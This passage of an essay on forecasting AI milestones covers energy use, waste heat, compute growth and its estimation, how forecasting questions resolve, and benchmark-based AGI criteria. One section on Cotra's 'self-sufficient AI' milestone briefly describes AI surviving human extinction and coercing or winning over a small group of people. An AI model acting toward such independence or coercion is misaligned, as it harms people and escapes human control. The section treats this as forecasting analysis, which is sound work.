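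The date of an energy milestone depends far more on the growth rate than on the threshold. One millionth of the Sun's output is a threshold 20,000 times as high as a thousandfold rise in energy use, but at a constant growth rate it takes only about 2.4 times as long to reach. For the same reason, errors in the statistics matter little, which is true of few milestones. If today's figure were wrong by 10%, the date of a thousandfold rise would shift by about five years at 2% annual growth and by about seven weeks if energy use doubled every year.

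The Metaculus median of 2314 also looks odd beside the table. Reaching the threshold that year would take steady growth of about 6% a year for almost three centuries, which is faster than the historical trend but slower than an economy of self-copying machines would grow. The median probably combines forecasters who expect explosive growth within a century or so with others who expect it much later or never. That would also explain why the median moves so easily, since few forecasters expect the event near that date.

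### Could Earth take the heat?

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Spread over the planet's surface, today's use comes to about 0.04 watts per square meter, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming by balancing the heat Earth receives against the heat it radiates away:

Δ*T* = *T*₀ × [(1 + 4*Q* / ((1 − *A*)*S*))^¼ − 1]

Here *T*₀ is Earth's average temperature (288 K), *Q* is the waste heat per square meter, *A* is the fraction of sunlight that Earth reflects (0.3), and *S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square meter). A thousandfold rise makes *Q* about 40, and the formula gives a warming of about 11°C. The real warming would probably be greater, because the formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere that would add to it.

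Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of 6°C might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that 12°C could make large areas uninhabitable for people. By the same formula, energy use a little over 500 times today's level would cause 6°C of warming. So people couldn't release a thousand times as much energy on Earth from fusion or fission without severe harm. Fossil fuels would run out first, since all the coal, oil, gas and uranium that Nachtrieb and Smith list would last about a year at that rate.

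In theory, solar power would cause less warming than fusion, because it adds heat only by absorbing sunlight that Earth would otherwise have reflected. With perfectly black panels that turned all the light into electricity, a thousandfold rise in energy use would cause about 3.5°C of warming. But panels with a realistic efficiency of 25% need four times the area, and the same simple model then gives about 13°C, slightly worse than fusion. There also isn't enough land. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, an analysis discussed below, puts the output of solar panels on all of Earth's land at 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, only about 300 times today's use.

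A civilization could avoid these limits by using the energy in space. It would have to do so to reach one millionth of the Sun's output, which is about 2,200 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Both milestones therefore depend heavily on whether anyone builds industry beyond Earth. An AI-run civilization that stayed on Earth and kept it habitable could transform every part of human life without reaching either milestone.

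### Starting the clock at AGI

A question can separate the effects of advanced AI from its arrival date by asking about a fixed time after that date. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity’s energy consumption?* (2024) does this. A copy of the page from November 23, 2025 shows 28 forecasters and a median of 422,000 terawatt-hours (TWh), roughly 2.5 times the 2025 total of 600 EJ (about 167,000 TWh).

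That number is hard to interpret because its meaning depends on when the forecaster expects AGI. If AGI arrives in 2030, energy use would have to grow by about 18% a year over the following five years to reach it. Growth of 2% a year would reach it by about 2072, so a forecaster who expects AGI in the late 2060s need not predict anything unusual. Two forecasters could therefore enter the same median while disagreeing completely about what AGI does to the economy. Asking by what factor energy use will have grown since the year AGI arrived would fix this.

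The range of answers is also too narrow to express some forecasts. It ends at 100 million TWh, about 600 times today's use, so a forecaster who expects a thousandfold rise can only put probability in the open-ended category above that limit. In February 2025, when the question had 19 forecasters, that category held 0.4% of the probability.

A companion question by will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?*, stood at 0.3% with 46 forecasters on November 9, 2025. The phrase "under construction" is hard to judge. On November 5, The Verge had reported on a Google plan for AI data centers in space, and without a minimum size, a few solar-powered satellites might count as the start of a swarm.

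### What the milestone would miss

Even people who expect explosive growth expect energy use to rise late. *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, argues that growth in physical industry will begin after AI has sharply accelerated its own development, and will be slower. A government that waited for energy statistics to show this growth would act years after the AI systems that mattered had been built and deployed.

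AI might also change the world without using much energy. The human brain runs on only 20 watts, according to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. If AI matched that efficiency, running the equivalent of eight billion brains would take 160 billion watts, less than 1% of world energy use. Data centers used 788 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the Energy Institute. That averages 90 billion watts, enough to run 4.5 billion such brains. Doubling that use would raise global energy use by only about half a percent, or perhaps 1% counting the energy lost in power stations.

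Energy use might stay low if all those artificial workers wrote software and ran offices, but not if they designed robots that built more robots. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses data on US industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Forethought's interview with him (Moorhouse, 2026), describes this result as holding even under heavy regulation and argues that competition would make it hard for anyone to hold back. A forum user who reposted the interview commented that Binder shows such an explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because industrial data can show how fast factories could build more factories, but not whether voters would let them cover the countryside. If voters refused,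 the energy question would resolve "no" because of a planning decision.

Finally, the data needed to resolve the question may be changed, late or never collected. The usual source is the Statistical Review of World Energy, which the oil company bp produced until the Energy Institute took it over in 2023. In 2025 the review replaced primary energy consumption with total energy supply, according to *Fossil Fuels Still Dominate Despite Renewable Growth* (2025). A question tied to the old measure would have needed a fallback rule after only a few years. The review also comes out six months after the year it covers. If energy use were doubling every month, it would have grown another 64-fold by then. A resolver could use physical evidence instead, since a thousandfold rise in energy use on Earth would release about 14 times as much heat as today's greenhouse gases trap. But this assumes that resolvers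 still exist and care about the question.

### The 31.6-fold bet

Because the thousandfold question takes so long to settle, the commenter who reported the medians proposed a bet based on Kokotajlo's median that could be settled sooner. If energy use grew by a factor of 1,000 between 2023 and 2031 at a constant rate, it would grow by a factor of the square root of 1,000, or 31.6, by 2027, halfway through that period. The commenter offered to pay Kokotajlo €10,000 if the increase by 2027 was larger than that, and Kokotajlo would pay the commenter €10,000 if it was smaller.

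Kokotajlo replied that it was "very false" to describe his view as constant growth. He expected AGI around 2027, superintelligence within a year, and a self-replicating robot economy within about three years after that. Until then, he expected people to keep building power plants at the usual speed. His median forecast for energy use in 2027 was the same as the commenter's.

Suppose energy use grows by 2% a year until the start of 2028 and then reaches 1,000 times its 2023 level three years later. In 2027 it would be only about 8% above its 2023 level, and from 2028 it would double every 3.7 months. Kokotajlo would have lost the bet even though the world was going exactly as he predicted. Drawing a smooth curve between today and a distant milestone adds the claim that the growth has already begun, which the forecaster never made.

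An interim question should instead ask about something on which the two sides' predictions differ before the energy boom, such as the date of AGI or the number of working robots. It could also ask when energy use will first double within two years. The fastest doubling so far took about 18 years, from 1960 to 1978, so a two-year doubling would show that an explosion had started long before energy use rose a thousandfold. However, this question would still resolve after AGI.

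The payout is a further problem for bets like this, and it makes Kokotajlo's refusal weak evidence of how confident he was. He said he valued money before AGI much more than money after it, so winnings that arrived only in an explosion would be worth little to him. He also thought that if energy use did shoot up by 2027, people probably wouldn't be around to settle the bet.

### The case for late milestones

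Late milestones can be useful to think about even if forecasts of them can't be scored soon. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but rarely about how difficult it would be to build the things they expect from it, such as Dyson spheres. Many use economic growth as a substitute. But if AGI multiplied world output by a hundred, we couldn't tell from that alone whether people had spread to the stars or whether AI could build weapons capable of taking over. Measured growth might even slow in a fully automated economy that was expanding explosively in every intuitive sense.

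Epoch proposes defining one technology concretely, stating assumptions about the available AI, and then estimating the time or resources needed. For example, the technology might be a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward. The assumption might be that each AI worker can replace a remote employee and runs on a single H100, a common AI chip.

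One objection is that engineering forecasts so far ahead never work. Epoch responds with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fueled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. Epoch admits that it chose successful forecasts as examples. Another objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch instead models something weaker. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build a technology within a few years, it argues, a billion smarter ones could too. This reasoning can't show that a technology is out of reach for a superintelligence, because smarter AIs might still build what the weaker ones couldn't.

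Epoch knows of only one public example of the approach, Binder's work on energy. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* starts from energy payback time, the time a power system takes to produce the energy needed to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days, and an economy that relies on such panels can't grow faster than they replace the energy used to make them. Today's large solar installations have a payback time of about a year, largely because their makers build them to last for decades. Binder designed a thin plastic film that lasts one year. Its payback time is about ten days, including batteries and 1,000 kilometers of power lines. After including factories and delays, he estimates that the energy system could double in ten days to a month.

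The design, which Claude models helped with, relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale. Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously and thinks that robots and chips may be harder to multiply than power. The calculation still makes the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil easier to resolve. Kokotajlo's path needs a doubling every 3.7 months, which the energy system alone would allow, so a skeptic has to point to another bottleneck or doubt that the robots will arrive.

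Cotra, who now works at METR, an organization that tests AI systems, has proposed "self-sufficient AI" as another late milestone. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she and the journalist Timothy Lee discuss this milestone, which AI systems would reach when they had enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra considers it a good milestone to forecast because it is fairly concrete and because AI would seem to need it before it could drive humanity extinct and survive. She thinks it will more likely than not arrive within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

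Self-sufficiency matches Cotra's concern more closely than energy use does, since a small population of machines could be self-sufficient without using more energy than humanity does now. But it is harder to observe, because the definition depends on what would happen if everyone died, which no evaluator can test. She concedes that it is "a pretty late milestone" and expects weaker versions to be more useful for policy, such as how many people a given population of AI systems needs. If that number fell to a few thousand, AI systems could rely on a small group of people they had coerced or won over.

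Forecasters could also measure progress toward this version. Cotra wants someone to map how much of chipmaking and power production robots already do, and to track how many people could disappear without affecting the AI systems. Lee would watch humanoid robots in particular, because he expects specialized machines to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs while still relying on people for the rest. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, but nobody has yet done the count a forecasting question would need.

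## Growth in computing power as a milestone

Energy use would probably jump only after advanced AI had begun to build factories and power plants. Computing power has to rise earlier, because a developer must buy chips and run them for months to train a new model. A question about compute can therefore be resolved years sooner, and its answer is still a physical quantity.

Compute also has a long record and appears to drive progress. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010. It argues that compute determines how fast AI progresses, because the most important new algorithms have been those that let developers use more of it. Models trained with more compute also tend to do better on standard tests, and Epoch AI gives this as one reason regulators use compute as a stand-in for capability.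 The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a chip performs) to identify models that pose "systemic risks".

But "compute" can refer to several quantities that grow at different rates. The rates below come from *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and Epoch AI's summary of its main findings. The last column extrapolates from each rate.

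| What the question counts | Growth per year | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in the largest training runs for language models | 5 times | 2.9 years |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times | 3.3 years |
| Chip capacity of the largest data center | 3.3 times | 3.9 years |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter | 2.5 times | 5 years |
| Electric power for frontier AI (a projection) | 2.1 times | 6.2 years |

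Two forecasters who both expect "AI compute" to grow 100-fold could give dates three years apart without disagreeing, because they could be using different measures of compute. Most question writers choose training compute, the first row, because it describes a particular model, but it is the hardest of the five measures to observe.

### Estimating a training run

When a developer doesn't publish the figure, outsiders multiply four numbers:

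training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed of a chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They fall short of the peak because they spend some of the time waiting for data or for one another.

Take Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours, which combines the first two numbers. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and an hour has 3,600 seconds. If utilization was 40%, the total is

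246 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Utilization of 30% would give 2.7 × 10²⁶, and 50% would give 4.4 × 10²⁶. The chip is about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, so if xAI used those throughout, the upper figure would rise to 8.9 × 10²⁶. Epoch's estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ is near the middle of this range. The true uncertainty is wider, because Epoch derived the chip-hours from what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up.

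Numerical precision complicates the definition of computing power as well as estimates of it. *AI safety forecasting questions* counts every addition, subtraction, multiplication or division as one FLOP, regardless of how many bits each number uses. This rule is simple to apply, but a developer can double its FLOP count with the same chips in the same time by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

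For some models, the only clue to training compute is a remark about cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI used that figure to estimate that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and thinks the model probably used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so nobody outside Anthropic could say with confidence whether it passed 10²⁶.

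Such errors have little effect on a trend drawn across 15 years, in which compute has grown more than a billionfold, but they matter a great deal when a forecasting question depends on whether a single model crossed a threshold.

### The 32-fold question

*Best practices for question writing* includes a compute question that looks precise: before 2024, will there have been a two-year interval in which the training compute of the largest AI experiment did not grow 32-fold? Growing 32-fold takes five doublings, so compute would have to double every 4.8 months, or grow about 5.7-fold a year. If it grew a steady fivefold a year, it would double every 5.2 months and grow only 25-fold in two years, so the answer would be yes.

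The answer therefore depended on which estimate of the trend a forecaster trusted. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a later question about compute, cites two estimates in its background notes. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the compute of leading models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which would mean growth of about 133-fold in two years. In 2022, researchers who looked at a broader set of models found a doubling time of about six months, which would mean 16-fold growth. Hindsight doesn't help much either, because Epoch's 90% confidence interval for growth in the compute of language models since 2020 is four-fold to six-fold a year, or 16-fold to 36-fold over two years, which includes 32.

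A threshold this close to the trend divides forecasters, and question writers usually want that. But 30-fold and 34-fold growth would lead to nearly the same world, so the asker would learn almost nothing about AI from finding out which occurred.

The question is also written as if growth were smooth, but the record changes only when somebody runs a larger experiment. Suppose compute grows by an average of eight times a year, well above what the question requires, but new records come 14 months apart. Each record is then about 11 times the size of the one before. A two-year interval that begins just after one record contains only one more, so compute grows only 11-fold and the question resolves yes. If records came every 12 months, compute would grow 64-fold in every such interval and the question would resolve no. A two-month wait for chips could therefore decide the question, which makes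 this another trivial pathway.

A question writer could avoid the timing problem by asking for a growth rate fitted to many large runs, but the answer would then depend on which runs are included. Epoch AI found that training compute grew by up to nine times a year among notable language models between June 2017 and May 2024, but only about five times a year among the largest language models after they caught up with the rest of AI around mid-2020.

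An early, simpler question on Metaculus, *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019), set a threshold of roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP and a deadline of the end of 2019. The 68 forecasters gave it a 70% chance, and it resolved no. They made their forecasts the year after OpenAI published its 3.4-month doubling time, and Epoch's later analysis found that growth at the frontier had slowed around 2018. One miss at 70% is little evidence about the forecasters' skill, but it shows how quickly a change in the trend can make forecasts on a short-term compute question out of date.

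### When developers keep the number secret

Nobody has to publish the figure needed to resolve the RAND question, which is whether a US developer, and separately a non-US developer, will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 1, 2027. According to its notes, developers often treat the exact figure as proprietary, so the criteria rank the evidence, with a developer's own statement first and Epoch's estimate second. If there is no statement and Epoch no longer provides estimates, RAND's staff will consult experts or other research organizations.

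These are careful rules, and they settle several cases in ways a casual reader might not expect:

- Epoch's confidence labels don't affect the result, so a "speculative" estimate of 1.01 × 10²⁷ counts as yes, even if the true figure could easily be half that.
- Epoch's database must give the model a publication date of May 31, 2027 or earlier. A model that finishes training in April and comes out in June doesn't count, although the headline asks about training.
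- If it emerges that a model published before the question opened had already used 10²⁷ FLOP, RAND will void the question and the forecasters' work goes unscored.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reports that in mid-December 2025 the consensus probability was 81% for a US developer and 55% for a non-US one. When the question opened in September 2025, Epoch AI's highest estimate of training compute was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4. Fivefold annual growth would have taken the record past 10²⁷ in about five months and to 2.5 × 10²⁷ by September 2026. On September 22, 2026, however, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

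The largest runs may have stopped growing, but it seems at least as likely that some developer had passed 10²⁷ without leaving enough evidence for an estimate, since the chip capacity of the largest data center was still doubling every seven months. If a developer releases a model without a compute figure, RAND's staff will wait for Epoch's estimate, but the criteria don't say how long, and they allow staff to turn to other experts only if Epoch stops publishing estimates altogether. Setting a deadline for Epoch's estimate, with a panel to decide if Epoch misses it, would close this gap.

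Metaculus seems to have changed its wording because of the same problem. Its 2021 question, *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, is about the true maximum by a series of dates. (A petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so training Grok 4 took almost six million of them.) The question closed to forecasts in March 2025, and its final resolution is scheduled for the end of 2030. A newer question on the site is about the "highest estimated computation" instead. Adding "estimated" means the question can be resolved with a figure that exists, but forecasters are now partly predicting what an estimator will publish.

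Relying on a government to supply the number can be worse. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the US government would find, before 2026, that a model had used at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Metaculus annulled the question in January 2025, when its 31 forecasters put the probability at 90%, probably because President Trump had just revoked the executive order that required developers to report runs of that size. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 exceeded the threshold fivefold later that year, so the underlying event did happen before the deadline, but the official process for detecting it no longer existed.

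### GPT-5 and the definition of a training run

Until 2025, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times the training compute of the last. To follow this pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search, but a forecaster who used 10²⁷ FLOP as the sign of a new generation would not have counted it as one.

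Epoch's explanation concerns the two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training then improves its behavior, increasingly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to scale up post-training. Epoch roughly estimates that this let them cut pre-training compute about tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, instead of $200 million and $2 million for GPT-4.5.

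OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks the company lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments, while competitors, especially Anthropic, were ahead in coding. So the fall in compute reflected a product deadline as well as a technical advance. Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute was growing so fast (by one estimate, tenfold every four months) that it would soon make up a large part of the total. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months.

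GPT-5 also shows how much the measured trend depends on which compute is counted. Epoch counts only the final training run. If it had included experiments, its figures would probably have shown an increase in compute with GPT-5, since estimates of OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Final runs used a minority of research compute at all three companies Epoch examined, which were OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch also asks whether the total for a model that learns from a larger model's text should include the compute used to train the larger one.

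One question writer on Manifold tried to measure the shift between stages directly with *End of pre-training era for language models*, which asks whether, before 2026, a language model near the frontier will use more FLOP in fine-tuning than in pre-training. The criteria count all reinforcement learning as fine-tuning, and training on a mixture of text and images as pre-training. They were clear enough, but the data needed to apply them weren't available. The best candidate was Grok 4. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. That figure compares the two models' reinforcement learning and doesn't establish how much compute either used in pre-training. In January 2026 the question writer couldn't tell whether the event had occurred and reopened trading until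 the end of the year. If the answer is still unclear then, the question will resolve "N/A".

Record training compute can diverge for years from the compute used to train the best models. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the leading models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, even though the largest runs were growing fivefold a year. Some of the most expensive models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat cheaper ones. A question about the largest run therefore measures the most compute anyone has used to train a model, but that model may not be among the best.

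Compute used after training also raises capability. A model can work longer on a problem before it answers, and a count of training FLOP does not include this inference compute. Two models with the same training FLOP could perform very differently if one runs for an hour and the other for a second.

### What a FLOP buys

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations, so a fixed amount of training compute yields more capability each year. Researchers dispute how much more, partly because they measure different things. The think tank CNAS estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. But this includes the effect of cheaper chips, which reduce the price of a FLOP but not the number needed. Epoch AI's tenfold saving from reasoning methods applies only to pre-training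 and varies with the test. Epoch also estimates that the cost of running a finished model at fixed performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

Disagreement about how fast algorithmic efficiency improves makes distant compute milestones hard to interpret. If the number of operations needed for a given result halves every year, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2030 will achieve what would have taken 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. If it falls to a quarter each year, the same run will achieve what would have taken 2.6 × 10²⁸. A forecaster could therefore predict the size of the largest run in 2030 exactly and still misjudge its equivalent in 2026 compute by a factor of 16.

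*AI safety forecasting questions* suggests asking about efficiency directly. For each test in a large collection, *C*₁ is the compute needed in April 2023 to reach the best performance at that time, and *C*₂ is the compute needed for the same performance at a later date. The number of halvings is log₂(*C*₁/*C*₂), so a fall from 8 × 10²⁰ to 10²⁰ FLOP would be three halvings. The question resolves as a council's best estimate of the average across all the tests. The weakness is that somebody has to find the least compute that matches an old result, and developers have little reason to spend money on that.

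Regulators face the same drift when they write a fixed threshold into law. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. If the threshold instead covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A relative threshold would also keep a forecasting question from becoming outdated, but it requires knowing the size of the largest run, the figure developers are least willing to disclose.

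Pistillo, Van Arsdale and Heim (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, accept that training compute is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be. They would use a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. A compute milestone could reasonably serve the same purpose in forecasting. Crossing 10²⁷ FLOP is a good reason to test a model, but forecasters would still need the test results.

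### Why inputs are still worth forecasting

Despite these problems, compute has an advantage over measures of AI's effects because people can observe much of it before those effects appear. A large data center is much harder to keep secret than a training run, since it needs land, permits, cooling and a grid connection, and can draw as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI tracks construction through permits and satellite images. The largest site it knew of in September 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and the capacity of roughly 700,000 H100s.

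Financial and corporate disclosures also help. OpenAI published the total power capacity of its data centers, which Epoch AI converted to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute as they prepared to go public. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity of five leading developers. A question about a developer's total capacity is therefore more likely to have a clear answer than one about its largest training run.

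Total computing capacity is less closely tied to any particular model than a count of pre-training FLOP is. It includes chips that serve customers and run experiments, so OpenAI could double it to handle more users without training anything larger. This drawback matters less now that developers gain so much from experiments, reinforcement learning and inference, which total capacity includes and pre-training FLOP leaves out.

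*AI in 2030* makes the strongest case for forecasting from inputs. It expects the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models when it was written, on clusters that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It then predicts continued gains on tests where scaling already helps, and treats those gains as a minimum for what AI will be able to do. It doesn't predict when AI will match people at every cognitive task, because some abilities have improved little with scale and nobody knows how much compute they need.

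According to the same report, a frontier training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI chips while it operates. Runs have grown by four to five times a year, but the report expects installed capacity to grow by only 2.3 times a year. If both rates continued, a single run would need every AI chip in the world within about five to seven years. Growth in the largest runs has to slow before then, unless developers train for much longer or chip production speeds up. The answer to a milestone question about another millionfold rise therefore depends mostly on how many chips factories can make.

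Measuring inputs such as compute can also help explain why a forecast about capability failed. Suppose a forecaster predicts in 2026 that AI will run a company's research by 2029, assuming compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and the prediction fails. If compute grew as she assumed, she was probably wrong about what it can do. If investors lost interest in 2027 and construction stopped, she may still be right about what compute can do, but she needs a new estimate of when the chips will arrive.

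## Test scores and lists of tasks as milestones

Capability has to be tested directly. Metaculus's two best-known questions about AGI each list four tests and resolve to the date when a single AI system can pass them all.

### The "weakly general" question

Anthony (2020) posed the easier question in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, cites the difficulty of defining AGI and uses established benchmarks instead, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. A typical college-educated person should find all four tests easy.

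| Test | What the system has to do | Ability it samples | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Conversation | The contest has ended |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on a robust version, such as WinoGrande | Common sense | Widely seen as met |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of students from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Mathematical reasoning | Score met; outsiders can't check the training data |
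| Montezuma's Revenge | Explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Learning by exploration | No accepted demonstration |

The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest that offered a silver medal for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person in typed conversation. A Winograd schema contains a pronoun, and grammar alone doesn't show what it refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the reader has to know something about objects to see that "it" means the trophy. Learning programs did poorly for years at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984, because the player gets few rewards along the way.

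The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects on the screen while it plays a video game. This excludes a bundle of specialist programs behind one interface, but doesn't clearly exclude a single network trained on each of the four tests in turn.

People who follow the question disagree about which of its four requirements are still unmet. In a post that Blockchain News dates to February 14, 2026, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test and GPT-4 with passing the SAT, according to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, and thought only the Atari game remained. But *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) ranks the Turing test as the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. Judges can change their questions as they discover a machine's weaknesses.

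Some of the obstacles have little to do with ability. In September 2021, five forecasters began predicting Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), with a median of 2031. Metaculus resolved it as "ambiguous" a month later, probably because the contest no longer existed. Somebody could organize a similar test, but developers train their chatbots to say that they are AI. One trader on Manifold sold his position in a market involving a Turing test for this reason. He thought the question would not be answered until somebody bothered to run the test and somebody else built a leading model that would pose as human.

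The SAT condition could exclude a model for having trained on too many SAT exams. This rule was meant to stop systems from passing by memorizing old exams, but developers now train on a large part of the internet and rarely publish a list of what they used. A model that scores 100% may have seen hundreds of SAT exams, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it had.

For Montezuma's Revenge, the best evidence from a general-purpose system is informal. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* tests Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a computer through its screen. Operator saw too poorly to play the real game, so the tester built a simplified one. Operator recognized the hazards and worked out how to use a poorly explained grappling tool. Then it got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see that it was climbing, and it won only after the tester explained this. The tester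 concluded that AI now met the original intent of the criterion, though not its exact terms. That is generous, because Operator won one small game with hints, while the criterion required 24 rooms, played from "just visual inputs and standard controls."

A developer can also settle the question without a public exam by making a "confident credible statement" that its system could pass. But a company gains little by vouching for its model's skill at a 1984 video game, and it would have to disclose something about its training data to vouch for the SAT condition. If anyone disputes the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it.

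### The harder list

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a higher bar. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies its criteria, lists them in full:

- The system reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which judges may send text, images and audio and try to expose it with difficult questions.
- It controls a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions written for people.
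- On a large set of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, known as MMLU, it averages at least 90% and gets at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS on the first attempt.

The same rule about unity applies. The model car adds manual work, which the easier list leaves out, and the minimum score in every MMLU subject is meant to catch systems with gaps in their knowledge. Language models can already attempt the exam questions and programming problems, but the car requires a robot, and the Turing test requires an organizer and, as before, a model that will claim to be a person.

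Both lists require every test to be passed, so the date depends on the last one. The harder question could therefore remain unresolved even if an AI system did all the world's office work, because the system couldn't handle the small parts of a model Ferrari. If each of the four tests independently had an 80% chance of a successful demonstration by 2030, the chance of all four would be 0.8⁴, or 41%.

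A false alarm is also possible, since every task on both lists is short. A system might pass them all and still be unable to run a month-long project. Traders in a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the market's creator won't consider the system that resolves the harder question to be AGI. The creator worried that a rigid model could meet the criteria but be unable to acquire any truly new abilities.

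### Why the easier date moved later

For most of a year, forecasters' median date for weakly general AI moved further away while AI models improved quickly. The October 2025 figures below come from the page for Anthony's question. The later ones come from Metaculus's question lists for June and July 2026 and for late October.

| Date of the forecast | Median for "weakly general" AI | Distance away | Median for the harder question |
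|---|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 |
| June 20, 2026 | June 23, 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 |
| July 26, 2026 | August 23, 2028 | 25 months | October 2032 |
| October 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | 10 months | November 2030 |

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median for the harder question moved about eight months earlier, while the median for the easier one moved ten months later. This doesn't fit the explanation that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI, because general pessimism should have delayed both.

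The third column suggests a better explanation. Until July, the forecast date stayed about two years away. Forecasters would produce this pattern if they thought each month brought the same chance, about 2.8%, that somebody would run the tests and publish the results. Their forecasts for a single test moved in a similar way. In December 2024, the median Metaculus forecast for when AI would be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge in less than 30 minutes was July 2025. By November 2025, it was April 2026.

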